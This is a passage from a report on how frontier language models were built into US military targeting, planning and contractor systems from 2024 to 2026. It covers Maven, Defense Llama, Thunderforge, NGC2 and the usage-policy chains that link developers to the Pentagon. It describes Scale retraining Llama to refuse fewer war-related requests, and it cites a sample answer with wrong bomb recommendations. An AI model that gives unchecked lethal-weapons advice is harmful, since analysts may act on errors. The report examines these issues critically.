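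In the Pentagon's demonstrations, computer-vision models search satellite or drone imagery and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. When an operator selects a box, the system suggests aircraft or weapons that could strike the possible target and ranks them by factors such as distance, time to strike and fuel. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

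The military was using much of this before Claude arrived. In February 2024 the Kentucky National Guard described analysts in the Middle East using Maven to find enemy systems. DefenseScoop's *Palantir lands $480M Army contract for Maven artificial intelligence tech* (2024) reported that once people had confirmed a target, the information could pass to the Army's artillery software "to generate fire missions". In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Exercises have no real enemy, and the two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. Whatever the size of the saving, Claude can't explain it, because the model was not yet available on secret networks.

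### The Maven contracts to 2025

On 29 May 2024 the Pentagon announced that the Army had awarded Palantir a five-year, fixed-price contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System prototype. The Army had advertised for bids online and received one. Each order would set its own funding and place of work, and the Army expected the work to finish by 28 May 2029. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract was meant to expand the system from a small group of testers to thousands of users at five combatant commands and on the Joint Staff.

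Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defence growth, told reporters that the company would also integrate other firms' AI under the contract, including any new AI tool that the government bought and wanted in Maven. Claude arrived six months later. If the Army added it under this provision, it would not have needed a contract with Anthropic or even a new announcement.

In September 2024 the Army Research Laboratory gave Palantir another five-year contract, worth about $100 million, to widen access to Maven. GovCon Wire described the contract as support for all the military services. Maher's *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the original contract by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion, without changing its end date. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected demand to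 rise sharply over the next four years, particularly from the combatant commands. In September 2025 the U.S. Marine Corps announced a licence covering all Marines, in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

These ceilings reflect how large the Pentagon thought the programme could become, not what it had spent. The number of users is also uncertain. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told a House committee in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. He was asking Congress for more money at the time, so his figure may have been too high. CSIS puts the number at more than 20,000 in May 2025.

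The contract notices do not support calling Maven "government-owned, contractor-operated", the common shorthand for systems that the state owns and a company runs. In its notice of the 2025 increase, published in ClearanceJobs' *DEFENSE CONTRACTS VALUED AT $7.5 MILLION AND ABOVE*, the Pentagon said that the money was for "software licenses". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the Marines also paid for Maven by licence. Buyers license software that someone else owns, so the platform appears to belong to Palantir. The government presumably owns the intelligence data and some of the computer-vision models that the platform connects, and it may own the servers. If the Pentagon wanted to change supplier, it could take its data with it, but it would have to replace the software that makes the data usable.

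### What Claude did in Maven

CSIS reports that Claude powered all of Maven's language-model functions up to the spring of 2026. Palantir's documents list six basic capabilities for Maven, and a language model is known to power only some of them. The descriptions below come from CSIS's account and the demonstrations. Where these sources don't show what kind of software provides a capability, the last column gives the most likely interpretation.

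| Capability | What it does | Software behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Battlespace management | Shows forces, sensors and enemy positions on one live map | Probably ordinary data integration |
| Computer-vision detections | Marks possible targets in imagery | Vision models, many of them from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) |
| Target management | Takes a detection through confirmation, choice of weapon and strike | Probably workflow software, with an algorithm that ranks strike options |
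| AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution | Helps staff prepare and carry out plans | Unclear, though Palantir's demonstrations include a chatbot that proposes courses of action |
| Machine-assisted disclosure | Handles requests to share intelligence with allies | Includes a language model that works with a library of disclosure rules |
| Generative AI | Answers questions, analyses uploaded documents and runs agents | Claude, through AIP |

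The Pentagon divided the work in a similar way. From 2022 the NGA handled imagery and produced computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office managed the text-based functions. A vision model learns from a large set of labelled pictures to do a narrow job, such as recognising a missile launcher from above. Claude learned from a much wider range of material and can do many jobs, including explaining in plain English what the vision models have found.

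That explanation may be Claude's most important contribution to targeting. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA until 2025, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections, identify patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. He did not give an example of Claude doing this in an operation. If analysts did use Claude this way, it played a part in targeting even though a vision model drew the yellow boxes.

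An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official did not publish a method, and the two effects are hard to separate because people were gaining experience with Maven over the same period. The figure is probably best read as a sign that people inside the programme thought language models made a large difference.

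The evidence about three of the tools is more solid. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents that they upload, Maven Agent Studio gives them assistants with access to their organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic is a version of the block-based builder. These descriptions come from unpublished Palantir documents that closely match the public manuals. They show what users could ask Claude to do, but not what users asked in practice, how often an operator relied on an answer, or whether commanders required approval for every action. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets, but the customer sets the approval steps. Press reports that the military used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system in the January 2026 raid in Venezuela raised the same questions.

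### OpenAI's models in Palantir's software

Palantir could also supply OpenAI's models to military customers through its partnership with Microsoft, announced three months before the Claude deal. In its catalogue, Palantir gives OpenAI through Azure and Anthropic through Amazon as examples of models supplied through another company. An officer using GPT-4 in AIP would therefore reach OpenAI's model through two other companies, with Palantir supplying the application and Microsoft running the model.

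Two companies, Amazon and Palantir, also stood between Anthropic and Claude's users, but Anthropic was in a stronger position than OpenAI had been with GPT-4. Anthropic had joined the announcement and knew who the customers would be, and Palantir had accepted a version of its policy. In OpenAI's case, Palantir would have dealt with Microsoft under Microsoft's terms, and any rule from OpenAI would have reached the Army only through both companies' contracts.

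Claude also had a head start, running in Palantir's level 6 environment about three months before Microsoft got approval to run OpenAI's models on secret data. Maven's users kept Claude after that. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor, and that connecting another model to classified systems took a lot of work. Until someone did that work, analysts could not use GPT-4 in Maven, even though it was available in Microsoft's secret cloud.

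## 2024 to 2026: Scale AI adapts, tests and connects models for defence customers

Scale AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2016, connects other companies' models to military data, as Palantir does. It also retrains models for military users, and the Pentagon has paid it to work out how to test them. Scale began as a data-labelling business. It hires people to mark up images or to write and correct text, and AI companies train their models on the results. Fortune (2025) listed Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta among Scale's customers in June 2025. When Scale tests a model for the Pentagon, the model's developer may therefore be a current or former customer.

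### The contracts

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) found that the Army had spent more than $100 million on Scale's data labelling since 2021. This work mostly supports vision models, like those that mark possible targets in Maven. For example, Scale's annotators label infrared and radar images, and developers use the labels as the correct answers when they train and check target-recognition software.

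Testing language models is harder because a question can have many acceptable answers. In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired Scale for a year to develop a method. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024) describes a plan in which military insiders would write questions with good answers, and several layers of reviewers would check them. Scale would keep these pairs out of training data, so that no model could have memorised them, and use them to test existing models. Each model would get a "model card", a short document describing what it was suited to. Eventually, models would alert officials when people used them outside the areas Scale had tested. The public record does not show how much of the planned method the office adopted.

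In March 2025 Scale won the contract for Thunderforge, a system of AI agents for military planners. In September it combined most of its services in one agreement with the same Pentagon AI office. Any part of the Pentagon can use the agreement to buy data labelling, model testing, fine-tuning or Donovan, Scale's analysis platform, without a new competition, and the office pays part of the cost. The services run on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, according to Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*.

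| Work | Buyer | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labelling | Army | Since 2021 | More than $100 million spent |
| Method for testing language models | Pentagon AI office | February 2024, for one year | Not announced |
| Thunderforge | Defense Innovation Unit | March 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Labelling, testing, fine-tuning and Donovan | Pentagon AI office | September 2025 | Ceiling of $100 million, raised to $500 million in May 2026 |

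The $500 million is a maximum, although headlines called it a $500 million contract. The agreement began with an award of $41 million, according to the news aggregator Briefly's summary of an article in The Register. Harris, Scale's head of defence, wrote that demand had exceeded the original ceiling. Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's public sector business, said only that the Pentagon was "pushing the limits" of that ceiling, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Scale has not published how much the Pentagon has spent.

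### How Scale made Defense Llama

Scale had a language model on a classified network by 2023, when it announced that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was using its system. But commercial models often refused to discuss war, even after Scale had set them up for approved officials on secure networks, so Scale wanted a model that would answer questions about it. Tadross, a Marine Corps reservist, complained that an officer in an exercise might get the answer "seek a diplomatic solution".

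Scale AI built Defense Llama by further training Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policies on armed conflict and AI ethics. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) calls this dataset "vast" but gives no size. Training on the law of war should help a model explain the rules, but it does not guarantee that the model will apply them when someone asks it to choose a bomb.

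DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024) described two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example questions and answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually compare several answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Scale used human feedback mainly for tone. Tadross said his team supplied the answers it would have preferred, drawing on the intelligence agencies' style guides. That sounds more like extra supervised fine-tuning than the usual comparisons, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning Scale did.

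Defense Llama runs only inside Donovan, in controlled government environments. At its launch on 4 November 2024, Tadross said that some users at combatant commands already had it, but he would not name the networks or units. Scale also offered to connect the model to command-and-control software and intelligence tools. On a later product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, Scale calls it "Defense LLM" and advertises it for target analysis, still with Llama 3 as its base.

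### Meta's permission

Meta's rules, as quoted by TweakTown, had prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On the day Scale launched Defense Llama, Meta announced that US agencies and contractors working on national security could use its models. It named more than a dozen partners, including Scale and the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. Meta appears to have exempted these users while keeping the general ban.

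When Meta announced the exception, Scale's engineers had already spent about a year on Defense Llama, and military users had the model on classified networks. Meta released Llama 3 only in April 2024, so the first months probably went into preparing data or working with older models. Scale needed Meta's consent because anyone who downloads Llama accepts Meta's terms directly. It had no separate rights like those Microsoft had to OpenAI's models. Meta probably gave its consent privately, since Scale described the project as a collaboration and its announcement included a statement of support from Meta's chief strategy officer, David Wehner. Meta was also already an investor in Scale (Fortune, 2024). As with OpenAI in 2023, the public rules were misleading about who could use the model.

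The rules did even less to stop people who had no business relationship with Meta. Shortly before the announcement, reports emerged that researchers linked to China's military had used Llama to build a tool with possible military uses; Meta could not switch off their copy.

### The weapons-advice example

Scale advertised Defense Llama with an example in which a user asked which guided bombs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting harm to its surroundings. The model suggested three bombs weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds. The Intercept (2024) showed the exchange to weapons and targeting specialists, who all considered the answer useless.

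Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, found factual errors in the answer, including a reference to a 500-pound bunker-busting bomb that does not exist in the US arsenal. He also objected that the question specified a type of bomb and the destruction of the building, which ruled out the weapons planners normally use to limit damage. The question gave no information about the building except its material, and a competent adviser would have asked for more. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said no US targeting team would use such a model to choose weapons.

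If Bryant is right, the mistakes might never reach a real strike. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, worried instead that an analyst without weapons training might ask the question and fail to notice the mistakes. This criticism seems more serious, because Scale had trained the model to refuse less often, and a refusal would at least have sent the analyst to a specialist.

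Scale's spokeswoman, Heather Horniak, called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical website example as the output of the deployed model. The company added a caption saying the image was for demonstration only. It did not say whether military customers used Defense Llama in this way, and Meta declined to comment.

Scale had a point, since an advertisement is poor evidence of a model's accuracy. But the company had also chosen a very similar question for its live demonstration to DefenseScoop. Defense Llama gave a long answer that mentioned the target's hardness and its distance from civilian buildings, while another company's model declined to help. Scale was clearly marketing Defense Llama as a model that would advise on weapons, but it has published no test showing how often that advice is right.

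### Thunderforge

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, requested proposals for an AI planning system in 2024 and announced the award to Scale on 5 March 2025. Scale leads the project and builds the AI agents. Anduril supplies Lattice, its software for combining data from drones and other sensors, and Microsoft supplies language models. Scale and the unit did not name the other subcontractors, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025).

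The announcements also do not make clear whose models the agents use. Breaking Defense reported that Microsoft and Scale had each developed some of them. The Defense Innovation Unit, in a release quoted by AI for Less Suffering, wrote of models "enabled by Microsoft", which could include models that Microsoft only hosts. OpenAI's models are the most likely candidates, because Microsoft had been selling them to the government since 2023, but the announcements do not mention OpenAI. If Thunderforge uses them, Microsoft supplies them to Scale, which holds the government contract, and OpenAI has no contract with Scale or the Pentagon for this work. Scale has said that each agent can draw on a range of models, so the mix may also change without public notice.

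The agents are meant to help at most stages of planning. Staff officers planning the reinforcement of an island, for example, now spend hundreds of hours collecting figures on ports, bridges, ammunition and enemy positions from systems that do not work together. The unit's request for proposals, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), called for software that could summarise this material, draft plans and orders, play out several courses of action in automated wargames, and compare their advantages and risks.

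In Scale's design, separate agents examine a draft plan at the same time, each from the viewpoint of a different part of the force, and point out weaknesses. An agent assigned to shipping might flag that the plan needs more fuel than the port can store. Other software then combines the agents' analyses for the planners. The finished system is also meant to query military databases and run simulations, including one developed by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

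Simulations matter because language models can write convincing plans that make no physical sense. Bryce Goodman, who led Thunderforge for the Defense Innovation Unit, acknowledged this problem in an IEEE Spectrum article. beSpacific's excerpt of the article, *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, gave the example of a warship sailing through Australia. A simulation with an accurate map should catch that mistake, but it probably wouldn't catch an agent's wrong assumption about how an enemy commander would react, because it would take that assumption as an input.

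Scale promised that its tools would always be under human oversight. But Tadross told IEEE Spectrum that the system would move operators from "in the loop", where they manage each process, to "on the loop", where they judge the options the agents produce. A planner who sees only the finished options is less likely to notice a mistake made several steps earlier.

By 2026 there was little public evidence of delivery. In May 2025 Bob Stephenson, a senior official at US Indo-Pacific Command, said that the command was about to use Thunderforge in the second half of its annual Pacific Sentry exercise (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025). The command tested some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise that June, when the project was still at an early stage. A year later, *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026) still listed Thunderforge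 among Scale's projects but described no use in a real operation. The Defense Innovation Unit had planned to extend the system to the other combatant commands if it met expectations, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

### Testing models while selling them

Scale has an interest in the results of the tests it runs for the Pentagon. It announced Defense Llama less than nine months after the Pentagon hired it to develop a testing method. Tadross said the model came partly from Scale's testing and experimental work with the military, which had shown where other models refused requests. The Pentagon was therefore paying Scale to find faults in models that Scale would soon compete with. In Thunderforge, Scale supplies both the agents and the expertise for testing them.

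A company in this position could favour its own products without falsifying anything. It could choose test questions that suit them, or count a refusal as a failure when another tester might consider it a sensible precaution. Scale's engineers might also have known the hidden test questions when they fine-tuned Defense Llama, which would make a high score meaningless. No published evidence shows that any of this happened, and having military staff write the questions would reduce the risk. Testing experience can also improve a product. Even so, these risks are reasons to have someone outside Scale run the final tests.

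The problem grew in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta now profits if the Pentagon buys more from Scale, whose Defense Llama is based on Meta's own model. Defence sales also matter more to Scale now. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said the company was moving beyond data labelling into applications and services with a focus on government, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025).

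Scale replied that it remained independent. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or its customers' confidential information. According to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Droege said that Meta would have no preferential access to anything. These assurances address confidentiality, but a tester that protects every customer's data can still have a financial reason to prefer one customer's model.

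The Pentagon does not appear to have answered the conflict-of-interest question in public. It does not seem to have been very worried, since it made Meta-backed Scale a supplier of both models and tests in September 2025 and then raised the ceiling fivefold. It may also lack the staff to check AI contractors itself. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2022 Defense Innovation Unit review that found the Pentagon short of people and tools to assess them and "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later halved the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing. That office oversees major weapons programmes and might never have examined a chatbot, but the cut left others with fewer experts to consult.

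### What a developer can know after retraining

Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, but it had trained every version that the military ran. Meta knew even less about Defense Llama, because Scale made the last changes to the model's parameters and set out to remove some of the refusals that Meta had trained into Llama. Meta's safety tests of the original model are therefore weak evidence of how Defense Llama answers questions about weapons.

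To find out what had changed, Meta would need the retrained parameters, or at least a way to put its own test questions to the model. Scale could have allowed this before installing the model on a classified network, when it would have been much easier than afterwards. The companies' collaboration may have included such access, but neither has said so. Scale also sells software that lets government staff fine-tune and deploy models on classified networks. A military unit could use it to produce a version that no one at Meta, and possibly no one at Scale, had examined. If the unit trained that version on secret reports, the parameters would probably be secret too.

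Meta owns nearly half of Scale, but Scale's promise to keep customer information from Meta also covers what military users type into Donovan, including their questions to Defense Llama. Meta could withdraw its permission for Defense Llama and sue Scale, but the copies already on classified networks would keep working until Scale or the Pentagon removed them.

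## Late 2024 to 2026: weapons makers and defence contractors build in frontier models

When Meta opened Llama to national security work in November 2024, its exception covered weapons makers and consulting firms as well as Scale. These companies can use a language model for internal work, where no soldier uses it, or build it into something they sell to the military. By late 2026, contractors had published much more about using these models internally than about weapons that contain a frontier model.

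### Lockheed Martin and the services contractors

Lockheed Martin, the largest US weapons maker, hosts its models itself. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that it had added Llama to its AI Factory, an in-house set of tools for building AI, and to LMText Navigator, a program that processes large amounts of company data on Lockheed's own premises. More than 40,000 employees already had LMText Navigator, though some may have started using it before Llama was added. The company listed the tasks as code, data analysis and business processes.

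Meta (2025) described how engineers at Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced aircraft division, used Llama when they had to write software for the Joint Simulation Environment, a government flight simulator. They built a "virtual subject-matter expert" that explained how the simulator worked and helped them write compatible code.

A coding assistant of this kind is not connected to any aircraft or weapon. It returns text, which an engineer reads, runs and tests, and a five-minute wait for an answer does little harm. Many mistakes show up quickly because the program fails. A subtler error could pass the tests. For example, a simulated missile might fly slightly too far, and pilots would then learn the wrong range for the real one.

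Google does not publish Gemini's parameters, so Lockheed could not download it as it had Llama. In October 2025 Lockheed Martin (2025) announced that it would run Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's cloud software on machines in the customer's building. The companies planned to start on Lockheed's unclassified network and mentioned air-gapped environments without giving a date. The tasks ranged from research on new materials to planning supply routes. The release does not explain how much Google can see of the questions Lockheed's staff ask on the unclassified network.

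Lockheed Martin says it has also added IBM's Granite models to the AI Factory. Because the AI Factory now includes models from three developers, Lockheed can replace any of them more easily than a company that has built everything around a single developer's models.

Services contractors, which sell staff and software to the armed forces, are harder to trace. In November 2024, Notebookcheck reported a list of Llama partners that included Leidos, Accenture Federal Services and Booz Allen, one of the largest services contractors. The list gives no system or task for Booz Allen. A much smaller company, Legion Intelligence, built Llama into SOFChat, a chat platform for US Special Operations Command. Meta claims that SOFChat lets users write intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster, but it has published no method for either figure.

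### Anduril, OpenAI and the drone operator

Anduril makes drones, interceptors and sensor towers as well as its Lattice software. On 4 December 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to defend against drones. The companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone "threats and operations", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Quartz reported that the models, such as GPT-4o and o1, would combine urgent data, reduce operators' workload and improve their picture of the situation. Neither Axios nor Quartz named a cloud host for the models. Azure would have been the obvious choice, because Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology at the time.

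Radars and cameras produce readings many times a second, and ordinary tracking software already turns these into tracks, each with a position, a speed and a probable type. A language model would most likely work from the tracks. Other software would write them out as text, and the model would summarise them in a few lines, reporting, for example, that five drones are approaching from the north-east, two of them are heading for the fuel store, and one track is probably a bird. The operator would still decide what to do. The model could leave out a track or invent one, and an operator who has stopped watching the radar display would not notice. Engineers can test for these errors by comparing the model's summaries with recordings of past attacks.

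Speed also matters much more here than in an engineer's office. A drone that flies at 30 metres a second and first appears on radar 3 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds. If a model takes ten seconds to write its summary, the drone gets 300 metres closer.

The companies also promised to help "respond" to threats, which could mean anything from sounding an alarm to choosing an interceptor. OpenAI's policy still banned using its models for weapons. A system that shoots down uncrewed drones is easier to reconcile with that ban than one that strikes people, but Anduril's release, carried in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats.

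There is no public sign that the project went beyond the announcement. In October 2025 Anduril won an Army competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that aims a weapon at a tracked target (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). No published evidence connects OpenAI's models to the winning system. OpenAI's 2026 terms for classified work exclude deployment on vehicles and drones, so under those terms its models could assist such a system only from servers elsewhere.

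### When a model proposes an action

When a model proposes an action to a weapon system, engineers force its output into a fixed format that the weapon's software can read. For a howitzer, the output is a fire mission containing the target's coordinates, the type of shell and the number of rounds. Ordinary software can then check whether the coordinates lie inside the permitted area, whether friendly troops are nearby and whether the airspace is clear. These checks do not catch a plausible mission against the wrong vehicle. Only the person who approves the mission can catch that error, and they often have little time.

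The Army demonstrated such a chain at Fort Carson, Colorado, in November 2025. A Ghost-X drone acted as a forward observer and streamed live video over Anduril's network, according to ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025). Soldiers and engineers had spent a week training AI models to recognise the old vehicles that the division uses as targets. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told reporters that the software identified such a vehicle as a tank, "which generates the fire mission" (U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025)). A commander reviews each proposed target and decides whether to fire, according to Heininger's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (2025).

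The models that recognised the targets were probably narrow vision models, like those in Maven, since soldiers could train them in a week. The exercise is also weak evidence of accuracy in war, because the models had learned to treat wrecks as tanks, and an artillery unit that fired at wrecks in a real battle would waste shells.

Generative models have so far made proposals further from combat. In July 2026 the Army Research Laboratory tried out COA-GPT, an experimental planner that generates and compares courses of action for headquarters staff, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Its builders can swap components, including the underlying model, without rebuilding the system. Staff officers have more time to challenge a proposed plan than a drone operator with 100 seconds.

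### Several contractors in one system

The Fort Carson exercise was part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's programme to put its sensors, weapons and planning software on one network. In July 2025 the Army awarded a team led by Anduril an other transaction agreement worth $99.6 million over 11 months to equip the 4th Infantry Division, according to its announcement, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*. Lockheed led a parallel effort with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

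By June 2026 the Army had settled who would supply the shared layers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry together move data between the battlefield and the cloud. Raft, a smaller software company, keeps the registers of available data and services and converts data between formats. Striveworks, which makes software for training and running AI models, announced in 2025 that it would supply the AI platform and a catalogue that routes users to models built by industry or government. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and L3Harris were also on Anduril's team.

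In October 2026 the Army chose nine companies to build applications on these layers, and they were to share $93.6 million over a year, according to Ceder (2026), *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. One of the nine is Onebrief, which makes planning software for military staffs. The companies have not published a list of the models in the Striveworks catalogue, but as an illustration, suppose Onebrief's application sends a planner's question to a frontier model there. The model would draw on unit positions that arrive through Lattice and Foundry, and it might run on Microsoft's servers. At least five companies would then separate the model's developer from the planner.

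The contracts would make it hard for the developer to enforce a usage policy. Anduril has one Army contract for the data layer, and the nine application makers have separate awards. If the developer made Striveworks accept its policy, Onebrief still would not have agreed to it, even though Onebrief would write the prompt. A flow-down clause applies only within one chain of contracts, and NGC2 has at least ten chains.

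In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, wrote in an internal memo that the Army lacked the visibility and control needed to secure the prototype, according to ExecutiveGov. He described a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". He called for treating the platform as a "very high risk", BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. Anduril replied that the memo reflected "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform (The Sunday Guardian).

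Two months later Joseph Welch, who leads NGC2 for the Army, told reporters that the programme could now approve a new capability in days instead of nearly a year. He presented this as an improvement in how the Army evaluates security. It may be, but faster approval also gives officials less time to examine each new model.

On 30 September 2026 the Army awarded Anduril a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the data layer to I Corps in the Pacific, including $162.8 million for the first phase. Anduril had won the role in June, ahead of Lockheed. The company said that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command software (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Other companies can replace one another's applications, but according to DefenseScoop (2026), data, applications and AI models all pass through Lattice,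 so Anduril controls the part that would be hardest to replace.

### Models on vehicles

A vehicle crew can't use a model in a distant data centre when an enemy jams their radio link. The 4th Infantry Division therefore carried more than 160 small computers into the field in its May 2026 exercise, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI for the Army's network programmes, said storage and computing power hardly limit AI at the strategic level but do limit it for front-line troops.

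Memory is the tightest limit. In a compressed format, each of a model's parameters takes about half a byte, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion, the size of the larger Llama 3 model, needs about 35. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a computer normally reads all of those parameters from memory. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can therefore produce at most 50 tokens a second with the smaller model and about 3 with the larger one. A 60-token warning would take just over a second with the smaller model and about 20 seconds with the larger one, during which the drone in the earlier example flies 600 metres. Some newer designs read only part of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but does not reduce the memory they need.

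Heat and electrical power add to the problem. During the Army's July 2026 test in the Mojave Desert, soldiers cooled overheating equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water. A larger model would need more powerful processors, which would give off more heat.

These limits favour small models, which a closed developer could in principle supply, but contractors have other reasons to prefer open weights. They can copy an open-weight model onto every computer in a division without asking the developer, and they can retrain it for a particular region or enemy. Welch said the Army wanted soldiers and developers to be able to fine-tune models in the field. A closed developer also has good reason to keep its weights off trucks that an enemy might capture. An enemy could download the original of an open-weight model anyway, though a captured version trained on classified reports might still reveal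 some of their contents.

Meta says that EdgeRunner AI, a start-up, has built a Llama-based model that runs on consumer laptops without a connection and can help soldiers find a landing site or calculate food and water needs. Such a model is far weaker than the best ones in data centres and would not count as a frontier model. Soldiers would probably do best with a small model on the vehicle for urgent tasks and a larger one at headquarters for when they have a connection.

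### L3Harris and the right to set the terms

L3Harris, which makes military radios, sensors and rocket motors, has partnered with Palantir since late October 2024, according to L3Harris (2025). Palantir's software has since connected more than 30 of L3Harris's business systems. On 21 October 2026, Palantir (2026) announced that L3Harris was also using Palantir's tools and Nemotron, a family of open-weight models from the chip maker Nvidia, to build models trained on L3Harris's own data.

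So far L3Harris has tested such models only on internal work. The two companies will "explore" using them in the field, including with systems such as VAMPIRE, a kit that lets a truck fire guided rockets at drones. The release is vague about what the models would do there, but it mentions "mission systems pairing", which could mean matching a threat to the best available sensor or weapon. If so, the model would propose actions to a weapon system, and it might have to run on the truck.

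| Contractor and model | Host | System | Task | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril, OpenAI's models | Not named | Lattice | Summarise drone threats for operators | Announced December 2024 |
| Lockheed Martin, Llama | Lockheed | AI Factory and LMText Navigator | Code and data analysis | In use by employees |
| Lockheed Martin, Gemini | Lockheed, with Google's software | AI Factory | Research, analysis and logistics | Announced October 2025, unclassified work first |
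| Legion Intelligence, Llama | Not named | SOFChat | Intelligence reports and video | In use at Special Operations Command |
| Booz Allen, Llama | Not named | Not named | Not named | Announced as a partner November 2024 |
| L3Harris, Nemotron | L3Harris plans to own the computers | Internal tools | Company work | Tested |
| L3Harris, its own future models | Not named | Field systems such as VAMPIRE | Possibly matching threats to weapons | Under exploration |

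Heidi Wood, L3Harris's chief transformation officer, gave several reasons for the choice. She said frontier developers do not train on data relevant to the defence industry, and that L3Harris has special security requirements and needs outside companies to retain none of its data. She also said the company could "retain critical rights to terms of use using open-source models". By contrast, a company that rents a closed model has to accept the developer's usage policy, including later changes, and can lose access in a dispute. Some developers also attach conditions, such as the human review Anthropic requires for its newest models.

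Wood also said that L3Harris had outperformed the frontier developers in its own test environment within a few days and cut costs by 95 percent. She did not name the competing models or the tasks, and it is unclear whether the savings account for the cost of buying computers and preparing data. The announcement comes from Palantir, which sells the platform, and features Nvidia, which sells the chips. A small model trained on a company's own records could well do better than a frontier model at sorting that company's purchase orders, but this would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a task the company has not prepared for.

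Wood (2026), in *If the Best AI Wins, America Must Build It*, made a broader case the month before. She cited a Reuters report that Ukraine avoids depending on proprietary systems in its battlefield software. She also warned against letting foreign companies take the lead in open-weight models. The warning shows a weakness in her position, because L3Harris can keep its copy of Nemotron forever but will fall behind if American companies stop publishing good new models.

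Contractors had seen the risks of closed models earlier that year. A Boeing executive told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company had once sought a partnership with Anthropic and found it "somewhat reluctant to work with the defense industry". The executive spoke anonymously while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, so the account may be one-sided. Still, it shows a developer using its strongest leverage, refusing to supply the model at all.

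The government can cut off a model too. Capital Brief reported that Lockheed was expected to remove Anthropic's technology after the Pentagon moved against the company. It also reported that an investor in defence start-ups said ten of his portfolio companies were replacing Claude with another service for defence work. A contractor with its own copy of an open-weight model is safer from both a developer's refusal and a dispute between the developer and the government, although Washington could still ban particular open models, as it was considering for foreign ones.

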